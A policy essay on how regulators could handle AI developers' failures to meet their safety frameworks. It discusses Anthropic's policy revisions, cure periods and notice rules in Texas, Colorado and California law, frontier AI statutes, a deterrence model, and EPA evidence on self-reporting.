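Karnofsky replies that frameworks have to change as the evidence does. He argues that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can bind a company to measures that turn out to harm safety, and can encourage staff to satisfy the letter of a rule they think is pointless. He writes that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but he does not think every policy change should be hard.

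Anthropic's revisions are a good test of both positions because the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. The table lists four revisions, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic removed or narrowed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | A promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
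| 14 May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders, under its ASL-3 security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main route to the harms in question |
| 24 February 2026 | The implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low | One company pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
| 8 July 2026 | Access for all regular-clearance staff to fully unredacted Risk Reports; at least 200 employees still get them | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

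Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 protections. Its stated reason was about risk, but Karnofsky has since written that protecting weights from skilled insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both can be true, but an overseer who read only the official justification would not have learned that the original promise, on its stricter reading, was probably unachievable.

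The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to meet some of the higher safeguards without help from others. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

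Karnofsky adds that the old promise put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had concluded that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop alone, so staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He says he felt this pressure, but does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. GovAI notes that the pause had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. It also notes that the rewrite did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

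These are serious reasons, but the timing still looks awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required the company to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the company was probably not trying to avoid a particular duty. But outsiders could not have known about the year of internal debate at the time. A useful justification would therefore include when the company began considering the change and which duties would soon have fallen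 due without it.

Karnofsky argues convincingly for revising commitments early, because if a company waits until a promise is about to bind it, other developers will learn that they can scrap commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Anthropic also aims to avoid making the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This is a sensible test, and an overseer could apply it to the framework as a whole.

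It also matters which document the company changed. The February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53 covers all of these, so the company still had statutory commitments in these areas after it dropped the voluntary ones.

### Whether a change reaches back

A new framework should not excuse failures under the old one, though SB 53 does not address the question. Suppose a developer skips a promised test and releases its model on 1 March, then deletes the promise on 20 March. SB 53 gives it until 19 April to publish the change. If the new framework applied retrospectively, the developer could turn any breach into compliance within weeks, and the duty to follow its framework would constrain it very little.

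The 30 days create another problem because outsiders cannot see when a company changed its framework. The same developer might publish the new version on 30 March and say it had adopted that version on 28 February, the day before the release. Anthropic avoids this by promising in its voluntary policy to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. A regulator could ask for the same, or at least for the record of the internal decision.

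When a company cannot correct a failure in the way it promised, the overseer can accept a different correction, or none, and still record that the company missed its commitment. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin in its tests, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. The company later found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that existing techniques could not predict one with confidence, so an order to comply would have achieved nothing.

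### The FDA's three outcomes

Regulators elsewhere sort failures routinely. After inspecting a site such as a drug factory, the US Food and Drug Administration chooses one of three classifications, which the FDA defines as follows:

- **No action indicated:** the inspection found no objectionable conditions or practices.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** it found some, but the agency is not prepared to take or recommend any regulatory action.
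- **Official action indicated:** the agency recommends regulatory or administrative action.

The middle category works much like a cure period. According to an FDA guide, this classification depends on the nature of the problems and the firm's commitment to correct them voluntarily. The investigator who visited the site proposes a classification, and a different part of the agency makes the final decision. For drug manufacturing, FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* lists potential harm to patients among the considerations. The agency publishes most final classifications in a database.

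Separating the investigator from the final decision would work well for AI, and so would publishing the result. The classification would need a minimum standard and inspectors, which AI oversight does not yet have. The FDA measures drug manufacturers against common manufacturing standards, whereas American frontier developers write their own frameworks, so a company with a vague framework could earn "no action indicated" by promising almost nothing. ARI points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

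The FDA's labels also describe the state of a facility and what the agency will do next. An AI overseer would need to record separately whether people used the model while a test or safeguard was missing, because a developer can be fully compliant today and still have exposed the public last month. It would also need a separate label for false statements. And it should be more cautious about relying on a firm's commitment to correct a problem, since the problem is often a broken commitment.

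### Three failures sorted

If a developer releases a model on 1 March and publishes the system card on 11 March, it has met a clear duty ten days late. The overseer should ask for dated test records. If the tests were complete before 1 March and showed no serious danger, this is a corrected failure, roughly what the FDA calls "voluntary action indicated", and needs only an entry in the company's compliance history. If the tests ran between 1 and 11 March, the company released an untested model, which is more serious than publishing the card late.

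Suppose a developer's framework promises assessments in four risk categories and its report covers three, much as OpenAI's system cards omitted its risk tiers. The report alone doesn't show whether this failure can be corrected. The overseer should send the developer a notice asking whether the fourth assessment exists and give it a few days to answer. If the assessment exists, the developer can correct the failure by publishing it. If not, people are using a model that the company has not assessed for that risk, and the developer needs to put safeguards in place while it runs the assessment. If the developer claimed in the report to have covered every category, it also made a false statement, which stays on the record whatever it publishes next. A developer that says it has dropped the category should have to show that the change took effect before the release.

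When a developer releases a model before finishing its biological risk test, later action cannot correct the exposure since release, so a cure period that cancels the penalty would be wrong even if the finished test turns out well. The overseer should immediately impose an interim measure, such as strict filters on biological questions or a suspension of access, and keep it in place until there is a credible test result. If the developer had strong filters running from the first day, the failure is less severe and the filters may be enough. Intent will be easier to establish than usual because someone at the company approved the release, and the overseer can ask whether that person knew the test was still running.

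## Notice and deadlines in existing law

An overseer who decides that a developer can correct a failure still has to notify the developer and set a deadline. AI statutes in Texas and Colorado specify how to do this, as did California's privacy law until 2023. None of the three concerns safety frameworks, but they show how much the details of notice and deadlines matter. California, New York and Illinois do have laws on safety frameworks, but these give developers no right to a cure period, so the attorney general decides whether to allow time.

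### Sixty days in Texas

Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a few uses of AI, such as deploying a system that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves, and would not cover a late system card. But its cure procedure is the most detailed of the three. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires an attorney general who determines that a company has violated the law to notify it in writing and identify the provisions at issue. The state cannot sue before the 60th day after the notice. It cannot sue at all if, before that day, the company cures the violation and states in writing that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has made any internal policy changes needed to prevent a repeat.

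The notice does not have to specify what would count as a correction. This hardly matters if a company has left out a disclosure, but a developer that disagrees with the state about what its framework requires could spend the 60 days correcting the wrong thing. The statute also does not specify who decides whether a cure is adequate. Presumably, an attorney general who thought it inadequate would sue, and a court would decide.

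The 60-day wait applies even to violations that cannot be cured, because a court decides whether a violation is curable only after the state has sued. The attorney general would therefore have to wait 60 days before suing the maker of a chatbot designed to encourage suicide. An injunction under this law also requires a lawsuit, so the attorney general could not use one to stop the chatbot in the meantime, although other laws might help.

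The penalties do differ for curable and uncurable violations. A company owes $10,000 to $12,000 for failing to cure a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, which can soon become the larger sum. Sixty days would cost $120,000 to $2.4 million. The law does not specify whether the days of the cure period count towards that total if the company fails to cure.

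The penalty for breaching the written statement is only $10,000 to $12,000, the same as for the lesser kind of violation. This seems too low, because the attorney general relies on that statement when giving up the right to sue.

The Texas law does not limit how often a company can use the cure period, and the right to cure has no expiry date. A company could cure a violation in March, break the same provision in June and get another 60 days. The only deterrent is that the state could then accuse the company of breaching its earlier statement that it had changed its policies.

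### Colorado's narrower right

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law about automated systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

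The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also gives companies 60 days to cure a violation, but it limits this right in ways that Texas does not. The attorney general has to send a notice only if he or she considers a cure possible. A company can lose the cure period if the attorney general shows that it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The right expires on 1 January 2030, after which the state can sue without warning.

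Colorado's attorney general therefore decides before the cure period starts whether a failure can be corrected, whereas in Texas this is decided afterwards. Colorado's sequence would work better for AI. If a developer had released a model without testing whether it could help with biological weapons, an attorney general with Colorado's powers could conclude that no cure was possible and sue that day. But Colorado's law does not define a cure, list what the notice must contain, require proof of correction or specify how many violations count as "repeatedly". The attorney general may adopt rules that fill these gaps.

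Colorado also has a rule for violations discovered during a lawsuit. If the company corrects one within 60 days of written notice, the court may consider the correction when it sets the penalty. The same correction would have prevented a lawsuit if the company had made it earlier, but at this stage it can only reduce the penalty.

From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many of them companies failed to meet, and how many violations it considered impossible to cure. The reporting duty expires when the cure right does, so only the January 2028 and January 2029 reports are required. They need not cover how long repairs took or whether they lasted, but they should still be useful because there is so little evidence on cure periods in AI law. The office may struggle to do much checking, since legislators gave it $46,190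 for the first fiscal year, assuming the whole law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

### California's 30 days

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which the state began to enforce in July 2020, had an unusually generous cure provision. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, a business violated the law only if it failed to cure within 30 days "after being notified". Unlike in Texas, where a cure prevents a lawsuit over a violation, a cure in California meant that no violation had occurred, so a regulator keeping a compliance history would have had none to record.

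In July 2021 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that 75% of the businesses that had received a notice had corrected the alleged violation in time. He used the figure to promote the cure notices, according to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under active investigation, according to the rest of the statement, which Mintz (2021), another law firm, quotes. Therefore, at least 75% of the businesses whose time had run out had complied.

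This is encouraging, but it does not show that AI developers would do as well. Some of the failures were very easy to correct, such as a missing or hard-to-find link for customers to opt out of the sale of their data. The figure also leaves out how many notices the state sent and what happened to data that businesses had already sold. It supports the idea that companies will publish an overdue document when an attorney general writes to them, but it is weak evidence about whether they would complete overdue tests.

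California was also flexible about who could start the 30-day cure period. ZwillGen describes a case in which the attorney general's office counted the 30 days from the day a consumer group published a report about a company's deficient link. In 2021 the office released a tool that helped consumers send notices to businesses themselves. These notices might also start the 30 days, according to National Law Review's *Small Updates from the California Attorney General Create Major CCPA Impacts* (2021).

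A similar rule would suit AI, since outsiders have found most of the missing documents. A published complaint from a group like the Midas Project could start the cure period before a busy attorney general acts. But a campaign group can misread a framework, and a company would not know whether the state agreed with the complaint. The attorney general could solve this by confirming within a week that the office adopts the complaint. The cure period would then run from the date the complaint was published.

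The best-known company that failed to cure is Sephora, the cosmetics retailer, which agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million without admitting wrongdoing. The state alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them, had ignored browser signals opting out of the sale, and had not fixed these violations within 30 days of being notified. Sephora had let other companies track visitors to its website in return for advertising and analytics services, which the state counted as a sale. As in several of the AI cases, the dispute was over whether the duty applied, and a cure period does little when a company does not accept that it has a violation to fix.

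By then Californians had already voted to end the right to cure, by approving Proposition 24 in November 2020. Its changes to the privacy law took effect in 2023. The main objection to the cure period was that a business could ignore the law until a notice arrived and then comply without penalty. Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, supported a bill to abolish the cure period in 2019, when his office described it as a free pass. Voters decided only four months after enforcement began and eight months before Bonta announced his figures, so the repeal is not evidence that cure notices had failed. The state can still give a business time to correct a violation, but no longer has to.

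| | Texas AI law | Colorado AI law, from 2027 | California privacy law, until 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | Attorney general | Attorney general, if a cure seems possible | Attorney general; in some cases perhaps a consumer or advocacy group |
| What the notice must contain | The provisions at issue | Not specified | The alleged noncompliance |
| Time to cure | 60 days from the notice | 60 days from receipt | 30 days from notification |
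| Proof of correction | Written statement, documents and any necessary policy changes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Repeated use | No limit | The attorney general may refuse after repeated or knowing violations | No limit |
| Expiry | None | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2023 |

### What the frontier AI laws leave to the attorney general

Illinois's new AI safety law imposes largely the same duties as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and misleading statements. All three laws apply mainly to large developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including the report with each new model, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

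The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The penalties listed for California are from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
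| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
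| Daily penalty | None | $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles disclosure statements | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles disclosure statements |
| Right to cure | None | None | None |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment to the New York law cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment did not add a cure period.

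A developer that publishes a document late may avoid a fine even without a right to cure. All three laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation and set a maximum but no minimum. An attorney general could therefore write to a developer, give it 15 days to publish a missing report, and drop the matter if it did. But the developer could not insist on this, and the attorney general could still sue after the developer published the report.

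Unlike the Texas approach, discretion lets the state base the time it allows on the failure and the company's record, and go to court at once over a dangerous release. But developers cannot predict how the state will respond, and the public may never learn that it sent a letter. An attorney general could reduce both problems by publishing guidance on which failures normally qualify for a cure period and how long it lasts, and by reporting the number of letters each year, as Colorado will. This seems better than a statutory right to cure, at least until there is evidence on how developers respond.

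New York and Illinois also have a partial substitute for a cure period. Each requires large developers to file a disclosure statement covering matters such as ownership and contact details. A developer that fails to file one, or leaves false information in it uncorrected, can owe $1,000 for each day until it fixes the problem, after notice and a hearing. A daily penalty encourages quick correction while still charging for the delay. But a full year of penalties would total only $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest developer the rule covers.

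Illinois's audits may lead developers to start correcting failures privately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send the report to the state. During that time, the developer may know about a failure that the attorney general does not, and can start correcting it. This does not protect the developer from a penalty, but it will be in a better position if it can publish the correction alongside the auditor's criticism.

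A right to fix a violation before the state takes action would not necessarily protect a company from other lawsuits. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their frontier AI laws. California's law does not expressly bar them, and it lets certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Congress could replace all of these terms with a federal statute that overrides state law and either adds a cure right or rules one out. Federal proposals in 2026 included a draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. For incident reporting, each state already lets its officials designate an equivalent federal standard that developers can choose to follow instead. A developer that makes this choice and misses the federal standard also violates the state law. If the federal standard had its own cure period, it is unclear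 whether a developer that fixed its violation in time would still face a state penalty.

### How long the deadline should be

A deadline should depend mainly on how long a competent developer would need to make the repair and how much danger people face in the meantime. These two considerations often conflict, because the slowest tests, such as laboratory trials for biological risk, tend to concern the most serious dangers. It would usually be better to set the shortest deadline the developer can realistically meet and, if the danger until then is too great, to reduce that danger directly.

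Publishing a finished document should take days. New York and Illinois expect a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, when the facts may still be unclear, so a developer should be able to publish test results it already has within 15 days. Rerunning a test with existing tools might take a month.

The known corrections by AI developers are only a rough guide, because no regulator had set a deadline for them. Google's model card came after 22 days, which would have met a 30-day deadline but not a 15-day one. xAI's framework was 102 days late and would have missed even a 60-day deadline.

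Sixty days may be reasonable for the software that Colorado regulates, because a bank or an employer may use the same system for years. Frontier developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July, at most 60 days later, and GPT-6 Astra in early September, about 32 to 71 days after the full model.

Suppose a regulator had found that the preview's system card lacked a required section. The table shows when the time to correct it would have run out if the regulator had sent a notice on 30 June (the last day the preview could have come out) or two weeks later.

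| Time to correct | Deadline if notice came on 30 June | Deadline if notice came on 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 July | 29 July |
| 30 days | 30 July | 13 August |
| 60 days | 29 August | 12 September |

With a 60-day deadline, OpenAI could have released the full model before it had to correct the preview's card. If the notice had taken two weeks, it could have released Astra by then too. The missing section would then have described a model two releases old, and both newer cards might have had the same gap. A 30-day deadline would have ended before Astra's release whether or not the notice took two weeks, but probably not before the full model's release. Only a 15-day deadline had a reasonable chance of ending before the full model's release, and that depends on the exact date in July.

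The overseer could set the deadline at a fixed number of days or the developer's next major release, whichever comes first. The developer could still release its next model on schedule by making the correction before then. This deadline would be too harsh if the next release were two days away and the failure were a minor omission in an old document, so the overseer could use the release date only where the new model would repeat the failure or increase the danger.

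An overseer could reasonably start by giving a developer up to 15 days to publish existing material and 30 days for a test it already knows how to run. The developer could get 60 days or more for work that takes that long, but only with temporary safeguards in place. No one has tested these numbers on AI developers, so the overseer should expect to revise them.

### Extensions, pauses and interim measures

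Neither Texas nor Colorado law mentions extensions of the cure period. In practice, an attorney general can grant one by not suing when the 60 days end, but a developer would have to trust the office to keep its word.

The frontier AI laws allow a different schedule for one duty. Every three months, large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In California, a developer can specify another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the developer has to request one and the supervising office has to agree. Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement. New York's version is better because it prevents a company from granting itself more time, as Anthropic did in 2024.

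The same principle would work for cure periods. The developer should ask for an extension before the deadline, show what it has finished and propose a new date. If half of a report is ready, the developer should publish that half on the original date. The overseer should record the extension publicly, because otherwise outsiders will see only that the deadline passed with no apparent action.

A deadline can be paused as well as extended, and a pause makes sense when the developer cannot continue until someone else acts. Suppose an overseer sends a notice on 1 March with a 30-day deadline. On 6 March the developer asks whether a summary of its test results would be enough, and the overseer answers on 16 March. If the ten days of waiting do not count, the deadline moves from 31 March to 10 April. It would be unfair to count the overseer's delay against the developer, but the pause should apply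 only if the developer needed the answer to proceed.

The cure period should not pause automatically when a developer disputes that it had the duty, because every developer would then have a reason to dispute it. The overseer could instead offer a quick ruling in the first week. Texas has an expedited hearing for defendants who believe in good faith that they have not violated the law, but they can request it only after the state sues, when the 60-day cure period has already ended.

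Interim measures can make a model safer during a pause or an extension, neither of which does so on its own. Suppose a developer has released a model without a biological risk test that takes 60 days to do well. The overseer could allow the full 60 days if the developer immediately turned on strict filters for biological questions or limited access to customers it had vetted. If the filters stopped nine in ten dangerous requests, about as many would get through in 60 days as in six days without filters. A long deadline with safeguards can therefore be safer than a short one without them, though this calculation is optimistic because the requests that get past a filter may come from the most determined and skilled people.

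Existing law provides little support for this trade. Texas bars its attorney general from seeking an injunction under its AI law during the cure period, when an interim measure would be most useful. The penalty provisions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law authorize monetary penalties but not court orders restricting a model. When California wanted court orders against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, it relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

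New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers information about the company, not whether it has tested the model. The specific penalty for ignoring the requirement is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes.

An attorney general who cannot order restrictions can still bargain for them. In California, New York or Illinois, the office could offer to wait 60 days before suing if the developer restricts the model, and only 15 days if it does not. The restrictions should start on the day of the notice and last until the developer has completed the correction. If they ended with the deadline, the developer could lift them on day 61 without having corrected anything.

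This bargain does not work if the developer has published the model's weights, because a longer deadline then gives the developer more time for the test without making anyone safer in the meantime.

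## How a cure period changes a developer's incentives

A developer that can count on a notice before any penalty may choose to wait for it. A simple model shows when waiting pays.

### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose a developer cares only about money and is deciding whether to meet a safety commitment on time. Three quantities matter:

- *C* is the cost of complying, such as the staff, computing power and outside experts that a test requires.
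- *p* is the probability that the overseer notices if the developer does not comply, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).
- *S* is the penalty that remains after the developer has corrected the failure.

A developer that complies on time pays the compliance cost C. One that waits pays nothing unless the overseer notices, which happens with probability p. It must then do the work and pay the remaining penalty S, for a total of C + S. Waiting therefore costs p(C + S) on average. Complying on time costs no more than waiting if C ≤ p(C + S), or equivalently if S ≥ C(1 − p)/p.

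Under an unconditional cure right, S is zero, so waiting costs pC on average. This is less than C whenever the developer has any chance of escaping notice (p below 1).

The table applies this to a test that costs $5 million, an invented figure.

| Probability that the overseer notices (p) | Average cost of waiting if a cure cancels the penalty | Remaining penalty (S) at which punctual compliance pays |
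|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.5 million | $45 million |
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 0.83 | $4.2 million | $1 million |
| 0.9 | $4.5 million | $0.56 million |
| 0.99 | $4.95 million | $0.05 million |

Even if California's attorney general charged the full $1 million that SB 53 allows after a correction, the penalty would be enough only if p, the chance of detection, were at least 0.83. If that chance were 50%, the penalty would have to be $5 million.

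With a full cure right, a developer that waits saves C(1 − p) on average, where C is the cost of complying and p is the chance that outsiders discover the breach. Publishing a finished system card might cost $50,000 in staff time, and outsiders would almost certainly notice if it were missing. If p is 0.99, waiting saves $500 on average, which is hardly worth the bad publicity. If the developer instead skips a $5 million internal test and outsiders have only a 10% chance of discovering the omission, it saves $4.5 million on average. A cure right therefore weakens deterrence much more for internal tests than for publication duties.

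Some evidence from pollution control suggests that visibility matters in this way. *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2012) found that facilities changed their toxic releases in response to filing fees and penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

A developer can still profit from missing a publication duty if meeting it would delay a launch. Suppose finishing the system card first would have delayed a release by 16 days, and the developer earns $2 million in profit over those days. It would keep that profit even if the overseer noticed the missing card immediately. The remaining penalty would have to be about $2 million to cancel the advantage, although the card costs only $50,000. Allowing developers to cure late documents without penalty is therefore safe only if being late does not let them start selling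 sooner.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out reputation. Bad publicity works like an addition to S that no overseer can waive, and a developer that sells to hospitals or banks may fear it more than a $1 million fine. But a failure can't damage the developer's reputation until it becomes known, so the threat of bad publicity helps least with hidden tests.

The model also includes only the developer's costs, not the harm to other people during the delay. An overseer can only guess at C and p, and if it sets the penalty too low, some developers will wait. Waiting is tolerable when a developer is late with a document, but could be disastrous when it has not tested whether an AI system can help with biological weapons. The more dangerous the delay, the more the overseer should err towards a high remaining penalty.

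Many failures may be unintentional. An employee may misread the framework, or an outside laboratory may deliver its results late. A penalty cannot directly deter such failures, though it may encourage the company to check its work more carefully. If most failures are honest mistakes, a cure period sacrifices little deterrence and gets them fixed quickly. Nobody knows what share of AI developers' failures are honest mistakes.

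Uncertain rules make waiting more attractive. If a developer thinks a duty has only a 50% chance of applying to it, the average cost of waiting halves. For the $5 million test with p at 0.9, the remaining penalty would have to rise from $0.56 million to about $6.1 million to deter waiting. An overseer would do better to clarify the rule, since a penalty that large would also fall on companies that misread it in good faith.

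Finally, the model treats the commitment as fixed. Since SB 53 lets companies drop promises from their frameworks, a large penalty for missing a test may lead them to stop promising the test, which reduces C to zero. Heavy penalties are therefore safer for duties set by law than for those a company can delete.

### Credit for self-reporting

The main argument for leniency is that companies expecting a large fine may keep quiet about failures or avoid looking for them. Leniency can also save time. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists may get a company to finish a test within weeks by agreement, while a lawsuit would take years.

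The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both leniency and fines for decades. In a December 2025 memo, it adopted a "compliance first" approach and told enforcement staff to seek compliance by the "most efficient, most economical, and swiftest means possible" (Sidley, *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach*, 2025). The methods include technical assistance, training and incentives for companies to report themselves. Some environmental advocates expected more illegal pollution if companies came to believe that the agency no longer pursued offenders aggressively, though lawyers thought the effect would depend on how staff applied the memo (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus*, 2025). In September 2026, critics were reported to fear that the agency's retreat would have lasting effects on public health (Aldhous, *The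 Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, 2026).

Researchers have had much longer to study an older EPA policy, usually called the Audit Policy, which the agency introduced in 1995 and revised in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). Companies had complained that when they found and reported their own violations, the agency fined them for problems it might never have discovered.

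The Audit Policy depends on a distinction between two parts of a fine. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part recovers what the company gained by not complying. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. If it meets all of them except that it found the violation by chance, and not through a systematic audit or compliance system, it pays a quarter. The agency can still collect the economic benefit in either case. The other conditions are strict:

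- The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and, in most cases, correct it within 60 days of discovery. Both periods start when any employee or agent has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred.
- It must have found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required, and before a regulator would probably have found it.
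- The same or a closely related violation must not have occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
- The violation must not have caused serious actual harm, possibly presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broken the terms of an order or consent agreement.
- The company must cooperate and take steps to prevent a recurrence.

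If a cure right always lets a developer correct a failure without penalty after a notice, the developer has no financial reason to report the failure itself. Reporting means paying C for certain, while keeping quiet costs only pC on average. The Audit Policy avoids this problem because a company that waits for the regulator to find the violation loses the discount. The agency can also collect the economic benefit of a violation, so in the example above it could take back the $2 million gained from the early launch.

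An AI overseer could adopt most of these conditions, but excluding dangerous violations would cause a problem. Releasing a model without a biological risk test might well count as presenting a substantial danger, so the developer would get no credit for admitting the failure that the overseer most needs to hear about. A smaller discount, combined with immediate safeguards, would probably work better than no discount.

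### What companies confess to

Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared 137 cases in which companies reported their own violations under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999, about 3,400 violations in all, with the agency's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those in ordinary enforcement, where most violations involved other matters, such as actual pollution.

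The self-disclosed violations also seemed less serious. Their average proposed fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in the civil courts. A few very large cases affect the share of self-disclosures that were reporting failures. In one, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, reporting failures still accounted for more than 70% of the self-disclosures.

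Suppose a company faces a fine F, and the agency forgives the share x that reflects the gravity of the violation if the company reports itself. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, where p is its chance of being caught. Reporting is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine.

Gravity made up $2.38 million of GTE's fine, or 98%, and the economic benefit made up the other $52,264. By this formula, GTE could expect to save money by confessing if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 2%. The threshold would be much higher for a developer that skipped a $5 million AI test. If the fine consisted of the $5 million saved and $1 million for gravity, x would be one sixth, and the developer would confess only if its chance of being caught was above 83%.

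Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly, because they usually knew only the total fine. They also consider whether companies disclosed trivial violations to distract regulators from serious ones, whether paperwork failures are easier to find, and whether companies feared that admitting to pollution would invite private lawsuits. The figures may leave out some of the policy's successes, since a company that audited itself, fixed a leak and told nobody would not appear in them.

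A self-reporting scheme for AI developers would probably have a similar bias, with companies reporting late summaries and missing sections much more readily than skipped tests. The reports would still be useful, but an overseer should not take a large number of them as evidence that it is hearing about the serious failures.

### Whether self-reporting firms improve

Self-reporting is more valuable if companies that do it go on to behave better. Toffel and Short (*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008) tested this on facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The whole sample contained 19,986 facilities, only some of which had to report toxic releases.

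After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often. Nearly all the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent citations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance. The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) also concluded that the firms that disclosed had improved their compliance and environmental performance.

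This is fairly good evidence that self-disclosure can identify a company that is trying to comply, but weaker evidence that the Audit Policy caused the improvement. Even among facilities matched on their records, one that chose to disclose may already have had a new manager or a larger safety budget. The companies also reported the releases themselves, so facilities with fewer inspections might have become less careful about reporting. Accidental releases are easier to count than anything an AI overseer could use to judge whether a developer had improved.

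Evidence from American state laws suggests that the form of leniency matters. Some states gave companies a "privilege" that kept their internal environmental audits out of court, while others gave them immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, compared how these laws affected toxic pollution and government inspections. Privilege tended to reduce pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent it.

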